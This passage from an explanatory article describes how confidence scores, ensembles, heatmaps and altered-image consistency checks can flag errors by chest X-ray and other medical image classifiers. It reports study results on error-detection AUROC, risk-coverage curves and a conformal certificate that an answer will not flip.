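A hospital that can't rely on a classifier's probabilities may still be able to use them to rank its outputs. If wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, the software can withhold the least confident outputs and pass those cases to a radiologist. This kind of abstention needs no labels in daily use, but measuring how well it works requires them. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes such a system as having a classifier, a confidence or uncertainty score, and a rule for deferring cases. Developers can therefore try a new score without changing the classifier.

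### Ten outputs in order of confidence

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers about effusion and three are wrong. The last column in each row shows the error rate if the system keeps that row's output and every output above it.

| Position | Confidence | Answer | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Wrong | 33% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Right | 25% |
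| 5 | 0.90 | Right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | Right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.78 | Right | 14% |
| 8 | 0.70 | Wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 0.62 | Right | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 30% |

Error-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, seven correct and three wrong outputs make 21 correct-wrong pairs. If the outputs are ranked from most to least confident and the wrong ones are at positions 3, 8 and 10, they have two, six and seven correct outputs above them, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71.

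Coverage is the share of outputs the system keeps, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, using the numbers in the last column. Withholding the bottom three outputs lowers the risk from 30% to 14%. Withholding more raises it again, because the confident error at position 3 becomes a larger share of what is left. The system would have to withhold eight of the ten outputs to exclude that error.

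The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, here about 0.19. Lower is better. A perfect ranking of these answers would score 0.06, and a random one would score 0.30 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks the outputs. A classifier that makes one error in ten and assigns its confidence at random would have an average AURC of 0.10, better than the 0.19 in the example, although its error-detection AUROC would be only 0.5. For this reason, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, avoided risk-coverage curves when they compared confidence scores. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, chose AURC to judge the classifier and its confidence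 score together.

### Why calibration is a different property

The ten answers have an average confidence of 0.82, but only 70% are right, so the classifier is overconfident. Temperature scaling can lower every confidence value without changing their order. This would improve the classifier's calibration but leave its error-detection AUROC at 0.71.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which two models gave the same answers and ranked them in the same order of confidence. One model's confidence matched its accuracy, while the other's always lay between 0.9 and 1. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45 respectively, but both had an error-detection AUROC of 0.82. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to withhold, as it would be if it gave all ten answers in the table a confidence of 0.70.

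### Scores from one run of the network

The cheapest score is the top probability, which is the probability of the likeliest answer and the same as confidence for a yes-or-no finding. Another is entropy, which is highest when the probability is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1:

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With a decision threshold of 0.5, top probability, entropy and margin rank the outputs for a finding in the same order, because each depends only on how far the predicted probability is from 0.5. With more than two classes, the rankings can differ, but often only slightly. For everyday photographs in ten classes, *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a rank correlation between top probability and entropy that rounds to 1.000.

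With a low threshold, the margin can give a very different order. In the earlier pneumothorax example, where the threshold was 0.0098, a probability of 0.02 had a confidence of 0.98 but a margin of only 0.7 logits. A probability of 0.001 has a margin of 2.3 logits, so that answer is much further from changing. Measuring distance in probability instead of logits would reverse that order, since 0.02 is 0.0102 from the threshold and 0.001 is 0.0088 from it.

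### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image. For example, a faint haze at the base of the lung may be ambiguous however many radiographs the network has learned from. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, such as having few patients with a particular chest deformity.

To measure the second kind, developers can train an ensemble, which is several networks that start from different random weights. The networks should agree where the training images settle the answer and differ where they don't. One measure of disagreement is

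disagreement = entropy of the average probability − average of the networks' entropies

Suppose four networks all give an image a probability of 0.5. The disagreement is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, which suggests an ambiguous image. On another image, two networks give 0.99 and two give 0.01. The average is again 0.5, but the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637, which suggests a gap in the training data.

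Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. Developers can leave dropout on after training, run the same image many times and compare the outputs. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes 20 runs per image for a brain tumour classifier. Bernhardt and colleagues used 10 runs and saw no notable improvement with more.

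| Score | Extra cost | Main kind of uncertainty it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability or entropy | None | Ambiguity in the image |
| Margin | None | Closeness to a different decision |
| Ensemble disagreement | Training and running several networks | Gaps in the training data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout layers, and often 10 to 20 runs per image | Gaps in the training data, approximately |

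Neither method is well suited to finding shortcuts. If every network in an ensemble has learned to rely on chest drains, they may all miss the same untreated pneumothorax with high confidence, leaving no disagreement to measure.

### Do the elaborate scores beat the simple ones?

An early paper, *CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021), suggested that developers could detect errors much better than a simple confidence score does. It tested ten leading CheXpert models on 700 chest X-ray studies that radiologists had labelled for five findings. The distance between a model's predicted probability and its decision threshold detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.751. A second program, trained to predict errors from the model's output and five facts about the study, such as the patient's age and the number of bedside views, reached 0.881.

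The five facts alone scored only 0.595, so most of the gain probably came from using the model's output better. For example, the second program could learn that "present" answers are wrong more often than "absent" ones, whereas distance from the threshold treats both alike.

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by reversing the answers ranked most likely to be wrong, but the average F1 score rose by only 0.002. Reversing a group of answers increases the number of correct ones only if more than half of the group are wrong, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that. Some of the 700 studies came from the validation set that the models' developers had already used, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the error predictor at another hospital.

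Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia-like opacities. They tested ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, as well as TrustScore, which compares an image's features with those of training images from each class, and ConfidNet, a second network that estimates the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class. They trained all the networks with dropout so that its effect on training couldn't favour one score.

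No score was consistently better at ranking errors than the probability of the reported answer, and repeating part of the comparison with two other network designs didn't change that. Ensembles improved diagnosis, raising the pneumonia AUROC from 0.871 to 0.877, but didn't consistently rank errors better. TrustScore did significantly worse than the reported answer's probability on the chest X-rays. That probability had an error-detection AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but the tests didn't include a deliberate change of hospital for chest X-rays.

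Bungert and colleagues pooled CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, then held out either CheXpert or ChestX-ray14 to represent a new hospital. They also altered images with noise, blur, distortion and changes in brightness. The table gives AURC as a percentage, and lower is better.

| Score | Same sources | Altered images | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
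| Entropy | 15.5 | 18.9 | 23.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, averaged top probability | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| DeepGamblers, which trains the network to abstain | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |

Moving to a new hospital worsened the result by nearly eight points, and Monte Carlo dropout improved it by one. Some of that improvement could come from more accurate answers rather than better ranking. Monte Carlo dropout also worsened results on darkened X-rays and improved them on brightened ones. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores could reliably prevent silent failures.

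Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues later ran a larger comparison, *Failure detection in biomedical image classification under realistic distribution shifts* (2026). In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria cite both this comparison and Bernhardt and colleagues' study as evidence that no score consistently outperforms simple baselines across tasks and shifts.

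*AT-CXR* (2025) seems to contradict this. It describes a chest X-ray triage system in which fixed rules or a language model decide how to handle each case. When the system kept 80% of cases, about 1.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 6.5% to 9.1% for four ordinary networks. At an error rate of 5%, it could keep more than 98% of cases, while the networks could keep only 59% to 69%, so it must have been more accurate overall. We can't tell from these measures how much of its advantage came from better ranking.

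The result may also differ for other tasks. In segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour, *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) identifies agreement within an ensemble as the strongest sign of a good output. Outlines can differ in many places, so comparing them gives more information than comparing two probabilities.

Developers of chest X-ray classifiers have little reason to use a more elaborate score unless it outperforms the margin on their own cases. An error predictor like the one in *CheXbreak* is worth testing, but it needs labelled examples of errors, and the pattern it learns may not hold at another hospital.

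### Three hospitals and 303,768 decisions

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether confidence or heatmaps could identify errors after such a move. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, then ran both on 21,834 other radiographs from the NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they counted as one site. Each network assessed twelve findings per image, or eight for the Stanford images, and so made 303,768 decisions.

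The networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. On the findings each site shared with the NIH, the DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the radiologists' labels there were cleaner than the text-mined NIH ones. The transformer's average also fell at Stanford and rose in Hanoi.

The thresholds transferred much less well, and the mix of errors changed with the hospital. At Stanford, the DenseNet's sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136, and the transformer detected no oedema. But the transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 0.495 to 0.700.

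Chapagai and colleagues called each "present" answer a flag and analysed flags separately from "absent" answers, which makes the test harder. In the half of the NIH patients used for evaluation, 64% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong, compared with 3.4% of its "absent" answers. A score that simply marked every flag as suspicious would have an error-detection AUROC of 0.78 across all answers, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which of two flags was more likely to be wrong. Differences like this may partly explain why the figures in *CheXbreak* are higher.

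Among flags alone, the margin's AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.61 to 0.69 across the six combinations of network and site. It was the best single score in all of them except the DenseNet at Stanford, where agreement between the outputs for an image and its mirror image did about as well (0.616, against 0.607 for the margin). For "absent" answers, where an error is a missed finding, the margin's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.84.

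### What a score of about 0.65 buys

An error-detection AUROC of 0.65 means that a correct flag has a larger margin than a wrong one in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of the flags with the largest margins, the share of flags that were wrong fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network and the site.

The margin scored 0.685 for the DenseNet in Hanoi, at the upper end of that range. Of the network's 1,160 flags, 656 were wrong, an error rate of 0.566. Among the half of the flags with the largest margins, the error rate was 0.421.

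| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 504 | 656 | 57% |
| Half kept | 336 | 244 | 42% |
| Half sent to a radiologist | 168 | 412 | 71% |

The rule removed 63% of the false alarms, but it also withheld a third of the correct flags. A perfect ranking would have left only 76 wrong flags among the 580 kept, or 13%. The margin therefore helps in choosing which flags a radiologist should check first, but the remaining flags still need checking.

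A new hospital can apply this rule without labels by sorting its own margins and dividing the list in half, but it would have to label a sample to learn how many of the kept flags are wrong. The rule also doesn't catch missed findings. The DenseNet missed 985 findings in Hanoi, about one in every 35 "absent" answers, so a radiologist looking for them would have to review many correct answers even with a fairly good ranking.

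### Why a heatmap repeats the score

Many systems display a heatmap, or saliency map, beside each answer. It colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the output, on the assumption that a reader will notice if the network relied on the wrong area. Grad-CAM, a common method, measures how strongly each feature map affects a finding's logit, then adds the maps together, weighted by that effect.

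In a DenseNet, that calculation uses the same numbers as the logit. If A_k(u, v) is the value of feature map k at position (u, v) and w_k is that map's weight for effusion, the class activation map is

M(u, v) = sum over k of w_k × A_k(u, v)

The logit z is the weighted sum of the feature maps' averages, plus a constant b. Averaging before or after the weighting gives the same result, so

average of M over all positions = z − b

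For example, suppose the map has four positions, with values of 9, 1, −1 and −1, and b is 0. The values average 2, so the logit is 2, as it would be if every position had a value of 2. The map's average therefore gives no information beyond the logit, and the map adds only where the evidence lies. Grad-CAM shows only the positive part of this map, so it leaves out any evidence against the finding.

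A classifier gives a confident false alarm only when something in the image produces strong evidence for the finding, so the heatmap usually shows a convincing hot spot. For example, if a harmless shadow in the lung produces the same feature values as an effusion, it also produces the same logit and heatmap.

The vision transformer computes its logits differently, so this equation doesn't apply to it. Chapagai and colleagues therefore also used two other kinds of heatmap, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, while SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution by comparing the image with other radiographs.

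### Does heat in the right place mean a correct answer?

First, they checked whether the heatmaps pointed to the disease. For 57.5% of 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. For the transformer, the figure was 38.1%. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outlined area for 88.8%.

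A map could miss the exact spot and still help to identify errors, so the main test used a looser measure, called enrichment:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 93% of the heat, enrichment is 1.55. Heat spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1. The DenseNet's typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags fell below 1.

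The table compares the error-detection AUROC of the margin and of Grad-CAM enrichment for the DenseNet's flags, and gives the transformer's enrichment for comparison.

| Site | DenseNet margin | DenseNet enrichment | Transformer enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.522 |

Enrichment was close to chance in every case except the DenseNet in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP also did better for the DenseNet in Hanoi than at the NIH, so the difference wasn't limited to Grad-CAM. Both stayed near chance for the transformer at all three sites.

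Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment could improve an error detector that already used the margin and the mirror-image comparison. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH patients, as a developer might before release, and then used it unchanged. The largest improvement for flags was 0.005. The confidence intervals ruled out any gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

For the DenseNet in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated heat were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjusting for the other two scores, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right. Refitting the detector on Hanoi's labels corrected the direction but still produced no reliable improvement.

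Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose cardiomegaly flags always have concentrated heat and nodule flags diffuse heat. If cardiomegaly flags are mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another, concentration will predict errors at the first and correct answers at the second, even if it doesn't help separate correct cardiomegaly flags from wrong ones. The results fit this explanation, since the DenseNet's median score within individual findings was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

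Enrichment did help detect missed findings when the researchers refitted the detector with local labels. The gain was 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford and between 0.02 and 0.03 for the DenseNet at Stanford and in Hanoi. Heatmaps for missed findings were more concentrated than those for correct "absent" answers, as one would expect if the network responds to real signs of disease but scores them just below the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use its labels to set new thresholds and improve its confidence scores.

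### Noisy labels and no human readers

Errors in the NIH labels make every score on that dataset look worse. If the network correctly flags an effusion that the text-mining software missed, the flag counts as a confident error. These errors can't explain the modest results at Stanford and in Hanoi, where radiologists agreed on the labels. But some findings were rare at those sites. Stanford had only 16 images with a pneumothorax and 10 with a lung lesion, so the results for individual findings are imprecise.

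Enrichment is also a crude summary of a heatmap. A chest drain lies mostly inside the chest region, so a map centred on the drain could score as well as one centred on a collapsed lung. The study therefore can't rule out that a radiologist would notice heat on a drain and distrust the answer. The DenseNet's maps might make that difficult, because they divide a 320 by 320 pixel image into a 10 by 10 grid, and each square, 32 pixels wide, could contain both a drain and the edge of the lung.

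Only a study with human readers could measure how often radiologists catch such errors, and Chapagai and colleagues didn't run one. They cite a randomised study in which clinicians saw a systematically biased model's output along with explanations. The explanations did not offset the model's harm to the clinicians' diagnoses.

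## Testing an output by altering the image

Confidence scores and heatmaps describe how a classifier handled one version of an image. A hospital can get more evidence by running the classifier again on slightly altered copies. A radiologist who sees an effusion will still see it if the image is rotated by two degrees or brightened slightly. If the classifier's answer changes, one of its two answers is wrong, so it seems sensible to send the case to a person. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, applied this idea to everyday photographs. They expected correct answers to stay the same after mirroring, blurring or a change of contrast more often than wrong ones.

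The check needs no labels and works on a commercial product whose weights are secret. But it is worth the extra computing only if it catches errors that the margin from the first run doesn't already reveal.

### Averaging the copies or measuring their disagreement

Test-time augmentation can refer to two different calculations. Suppose a system processes a radiograph and four altered copies, and reports an effusion when the logit is above 0. It can average the five logits to get a better answer, or it can count how many copies give a different answer from the original and treat disagreement as a warning.

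| Radiograph | Original logit | Logits of the copies | Average | Copies that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5, −1.0, 2.0, −0.5 | 1.2 | 2 of 4 |

After averaging, B has a higher probability of "present" than A, 0.77 against 0.65. But B's outputs also disagree more, and by that measure B is the one to send to a radiologist. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) describes a chest X-ray system that records both the mean and the standard deviation of the probabilities over the original image, its mirror image and small rotations, and passes them to a second program.

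Disagreement measured in probabilities partly duplicates the confidence score. Increasing the logit by one unit raises the probability by 0.23 if the logit starts at 0, but by only 0.01 if it starts at 4. Confident answers therefore look stable even when their logits move as far as those of uncertain answers.

Averaging a model's outputs over altered copies of an image can improve accuracy or badly damage it. Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, averaged outputs over all eight orientations of a square tissue image, including mirrored ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.30 percentage points for models trained on tissue images and 1.28 points for general-purpose models. Averaging corrected 1.6 wrong answers for every correct answer it made wrong.

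Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found the opposite on three datasets of small medical images. Averaging over 50 altered copies lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 31.6 points. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so even a slight rotation changed many pixel values, and the networks had trained only on unaltered images. Quarter turns and mirroring only rearrange the pixels, but Medeiros also tilted, cropped, recoloured and blurred the images. Including the original helped when there was only one altered copy, reducing one network's loss of accuracy from 37.0 points to 8.6.

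A chest X-ray also has a fixed orientation. Mirroring it puts the heart on the wrong side, and a network that never trained on mirrored images might change its output for that reason alone. Developers need to check that an alteration is harmless to their own classifier before they average the outputs for altered copies or treat a changed output as a warning.

### Augmentation-sensitivity risk scoring

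Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, tested a version of the warning on MIMIC-CXR. Their method doesn't compare answers. It measures how far an image's embedding moves when someone rotates the image:

risk score = sum over rotations t of ‖e_t − e_0‖, for t = −30°, −15°, 15° and 30°

Here e_0 is the embedding of the original image, a list of 768 numbers, and e_t is the embedding of the rotated copy. The bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two, the square root of the summed squared differences. The embeddings come from RAD-DINO, a network trained on unlabeled chest X-rays.

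Shu and colleagues computed the score for 43,335 validation images and found the three values that divide the scores into quarters. They used those values to sort 42,918 test images into four groups, from the smallest shifts to the largest. They then tested three classifiers on four findings, with a decision threshold of 0.5 throughout.

Sensitivity was about 0.2 to 0.3 lower in the group with the largest shifts, although that group had the highest average confidence. The table compares the groups with the smallest and largest shifts for three of the findings, using the classifier built on RAD-DINO. The sensitivity and AUROC figures come from samples with matched prevalence.

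| | Cardiomegaly | Oedema | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, smallest → largest shifts | 0.778 → 0.556 | 0.822 → 0.684 | 0.829 → 0.535 |
| AUROC | 0.733 → 0.851 | 0.818 → 0.937 | 0.841 → 0.893 |
| Average confidence, finding present | 0.710 → 0.713 | 0.780 → 0.784 | 0.819 → 0.781 |
| Average confidence, finding absent | 0.688 → 0.839 | 0.767 → 0.920 | 0.766 → 0.902 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that the score exposes overconfident errors that ordinary confidence measures miss. They suggest automatically accepting answers in the two most stable groups and sending those in the least stable group for review.

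### Unstable images or a badly placed threshold?

The rise in confidence is less alarming because it occurred among patients without the finding, for whom a confident "absent" is correct. Among patients with the finding, average confidence fell or barely changed. That average combines detected and missed cases, so it can't show whether the classifier was confident in the cases it missed.

The higher AUROC suggests another explanation. If the classifier ranked patients better in this group but detected fewer cases, it probably gave everyone in the group lower scores, making 0.5 too high a threshold.

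Suppose the logits in each group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the stable group, patients with the finding average 1 and those without it average −1. In the unstable group, the averages are 0.3 and −2.5. The unstable group has a higher AUROC than the stable group (0.91 versus 0.83) but a lower sensitivity at a threshold of 0 (58% versus 75%). Lowering the unstable group's threshold to −0.7 would raise its sensitivity to 75%. Its specificity would then be 88%, compared with 75% for the stable group at a threshold of 0.

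Patients with the largest shifts were also younger, averaging 53.9 years old, about 11 years less than those with the smallest, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A younger group with less disease could easily have lower scores, regardless of how rotation affects the images. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that demographics or the way staff took the images may explain part of the result. They still found the gap after matching prevalence across the groups, but this control can't rule out much, because prevalence alone doesn't change sensitivity.

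It is also unclear what the embedding shift measures. A rotation of 30° is far larger than most accidental tilts and changes what appears in the corners of the image. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (2024) found that embeddings of rotated tissue images matched those of the unrotated originals worst at angles between quarter turns, probably because the corners had changed. Models trained on rotated images had smaller shifts. The risk score may therefore partly reflect an image's framing and RAD-DINO's training. The same RAD-DINO scores were used to sort the images for all three classifiers, so they didn't measure whether the other two classifiers' own outputs were stable.

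Automatically accepting outputs in the stable groups would be risky. The RAD-DINO classifier was worst at ranking patients in the most stable group, where only 18% of its pneumothorax flags were correct.

### What has to happen before an answer flips

Even a large shift may leave the answer unchanged if the margin is larger. Kalita and Singh state this condition precisely in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* for classifiers that choose one answer from several, where the margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

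Take a classifier that chooses between normal, pneumonia and COVID-19, with logits of 3, 1 and 0. Its answer is "normal", with a margin of 2. An alteration changes each logit by some amount Δ, and the displacement D is the length of that list of changes, √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₃²). The answer can flip only if

margin ≤ √2 × D

The proof uses only the definition of a flip and some algebra.

1. Suppose the answer changes from class a to class b. After the alteration, b's logit is at least as high as a's, so z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a.
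2. Rearranging gives Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ z_a − z_b.
3. Before the alteration, b's logit was no higher than the runner-up's, so z_a − z_b is at least the margin. Therefore Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ margin.
4. The difference Δ_b − Δ_a can't exceed |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|, which in turn can't exceed √2 × √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²). The reason is that 2(Δ_a² + Δ_b²) minus (|Δ_a| + |Δ_b|)² equals (|Δ_a| − |Δ_b|)², which is never negative.
5. D also includes the changes in the other classes, so it is at least √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²). Therefore margin ≤ √2 × D.

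If a slight blur changes the three logits by −0.8, +0.5 and +0.1, D is 0.95 and √2 × D is 1.34. That is less than the margin of 2, so the answer can't flip, and the new logits of 2.2, 1.5 and 0.1 confirm this. If the changes are −1, +1 and 0, √2 × D equals the margin and the top two classes tie. A large displacement makes a flip possible but doesn't guarantee one. For example, if all three logits rise by 2, √2 × D is 4.9, but "normal" still wins because the gaps between the logits stay the same.

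When a chest X-ray finding has its own sigmoid, its output depends on only one logit, so the simpler rule from the stress tests, with no factor of √2, applies.

### When the copies only repeat the margin

The first run already gives the margin, so altered copies can add information only through the displacement. They help if wrong answers tend to move further than right answers with the same initial margin. If both move equally far, flips can look like a useful warning but add no information beyond the margin. The table shows a hypothetical case.

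| Margin | Right answers | Right answers that flip | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 196 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 50 answers that flip, 20% are wrong, compared with 10% of the other 350. But among answers with a margin of 1, 20% are wrong whether or not they flip. The flips only identify answers with small margins, which the system could have found with a single run.

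Kalita and Singh prove that if the displacement is unrelated to correctness once the original logits are known, no score that uses the copies can have a higher error-detection AUROC than the best score from the original logits alone.

They then tested whether that condition holds. They made six mild alterations to each image: a 2° rotation, slight noise, a light blur, JPEG compression and small increases in brightness and contrast. Their consistency score combined the share of altered copies that got the same answer with the average change in confidence. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, the score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the top probability. It did worse than the top probability in every combination and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

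To test the displacement separately from the margin, they sorted the answers into ten groups by margin and compared right and wrong answers within each group. The displacement distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

Silent errors were no easier to catch. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share of altered copies that kept the answer had an AUROC of 0.508 for detecting errors, compared with 0.773 for the margin. In another set of networks, making all six alterations stronger lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

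Averaging confidence over altered copies of an image worked better than measuring disagreement. For networks trained from scratch on small photographs, average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies detected errors with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the top probability. In a different collection of 13 models, average confidence and top probability scored the same.

All these tests used photographs or retinal scans, not chest X-rays, and many of the images were tiny. The inequality holds for any classifier, but only tests on chest X-rays can show whether wrong answers there move further than right ones with the same margin.

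### Evidence from other medical images

The tissue experiments support the argument about margins. Chen, Foit and colleagues tried to predict which answers would flip when they averaged over the eight orientations. The margin predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.947, while two measures of how far the embeddings moved reached only 0.57 and 0.59. Embeddings from tissue models and general-purpose models moved about equally far, but the tissue models' answers flipped less often because their margins were larger. These results cast doubt on using embedding shift to identify unstable answers, though they don't directly test whether the shift predicts errors in chest X-rays. Neither the margin nor entropy reliably predicted whether a flip would correct an error or create one.

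*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) asked a medical vision-language model whether a chest X-ray showed a finding, then reworded the question instead of altering the image. The best-performing version of the model answered 91% of the PadChest questions correctly but contradicted itself on 13% of them. The entropy of the first answer predicted these contradictions with an AUROC of 0.82 on both PadChest and MIMIC-CXR. For yes-or-no answers, entropy gives the same ranking as the margin.

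Keeping only the 80% of PadChest answers with the lowest entropy reduced errors from 8.6% to 3.3% and contradictions from 12.1% to 5.7%. The margin predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.82, which leaves many flips unexplained. Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't test whether those flips could reveal additional errors.

The strongest evidence that altered copies help detect errors comes from photographs. For a classifier with about 70% accuracy, Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that disagreement between the outputs for the original and a single altered copy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81, no real improvement on the 0.81 achieved using the top probability. But a small network trained to predict errors reached 0.846 with the logits for the original and all five copies, compared with 0.813 with the original's logits alone. The network may have improved by averaging the logits rather than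 comparing them, so the gain doesn't show that disagreement itself was useful.

Chapagai and colleagues altered chest X-rays only by mirroring them, and this was rarely as good a warning as the margin. They had trained both networks on mirrored images, which probably made the test less revealing.

### Noise and attacks that inflate confidence

Running a classifier on altered copies of an image can reveal an error when something in the image has inflated the classifier's confidence. Suppose two radiographs both get an effusion logit of 3, one because of fluid and the other because of noise. The classifier is equally confident in both, but a light blur removes some of the noise and leaves most of the fluid visible, so the second logit falls further.

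Kalita and Singh found this pattern in photographs with strong noise. The error-detection AUROC of their consistency score was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the margin, depending on the type of noise. Blur was the most useful single alteration, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Across all 19 kinds of image damage, however, the consistency score was slightly worse than the top probability, at 0.828 compared with 0.835.

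A hospital would therefore have to know when to rely on this test. Adding the consistency measures to an error detector raised its AUROC by only 0.002 when the detector was trained on other kinds of damage and tested on noise. Training and testing on the same kind of noise raised the gain to 0.13, but that requires labelled examples with that noise. The benefit may also be small for chest X-ray classifiers that shrink their images, because shrinking already averages away much of the noise from a moderate reduction in radiation dose.

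Adversarial perturbations are the other exception, since an attack that maximises the training penalty also gives the wrong answer high confidence. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, the consistency score separated attacked photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. Embedding shift did better, at 0.91, so it may be more useful for spotting attacks than ordinary errors. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but fewer of those attacks change the answer.

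### A certificate that an answer won't flip

The flip inequality also provides a way to identify stable answers with little computation. Kalita and Singh combined it with split conformal prediction, using displacements instead of labels.

1. Collect n images from the hospital, without labels, and choose an error rate β.
2. Run the classifier on each image and its altered copies, and record √2 times the largest displacement.
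3. Sort these values from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. Run each new image once, unaltered, and certify its answer if the margin is above the cutoff.

With 99 images and a β of 5%, the cutoff is the 95th value. If that value is 3.1 logits, the system certifies an answer with a margin of 4 but not one with a margin of 2.

A certified answer can flip only if √2 times its largest displacement is at least as large as its margin, which is above the cutoff. For a new image from the same source, the probability that √2 times the largest displacement exceeds the cutoff is at most β. So the chance that an image is certified and also flips under any of the chosen alterations is at most β.

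In this guarantee, β is a percentage of all images, not just the certified ones. If a system certifies 23% of its images, a β of 5% would allow about one in five certified answers to flip. If it certifies fewer than 5%, the guarantee provides no protection, because every certified answer could flip without violating it.

In practice, certified answers hardly ever flipped. The table shows averages over 84 runs, and the guarantee held in every one.

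| β | Images certified | Certified answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

Certified answers were more accurate because they had large margins, so a margin cutoff would select the same images. The certificate adds a guarantee about flips, but the share of images it covered varied widely. At a β of 5%, it covered 63.5% of images for vision transformers on one photograph collection and 1.2% for convolutional networks on another.

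The certificate covered even fewer images after a distribution shift. With a cutoff computed from clean photographs, it covered between 0.02% and 0.8% of damaged ones. None of the certified answers flipped, but a system that certifies so few images has little practical use. The guarantee also no longer applies when new images come from a different source. A hospital could restore it by computing a new cutoff from its own unlabelled images, which is easier than collecting the labels that prediction sets usually need. For a finding with its own logit, the cutoff wouldn't need the factor of √2, so the certificate might cover more chest X-rays than these results suggest.

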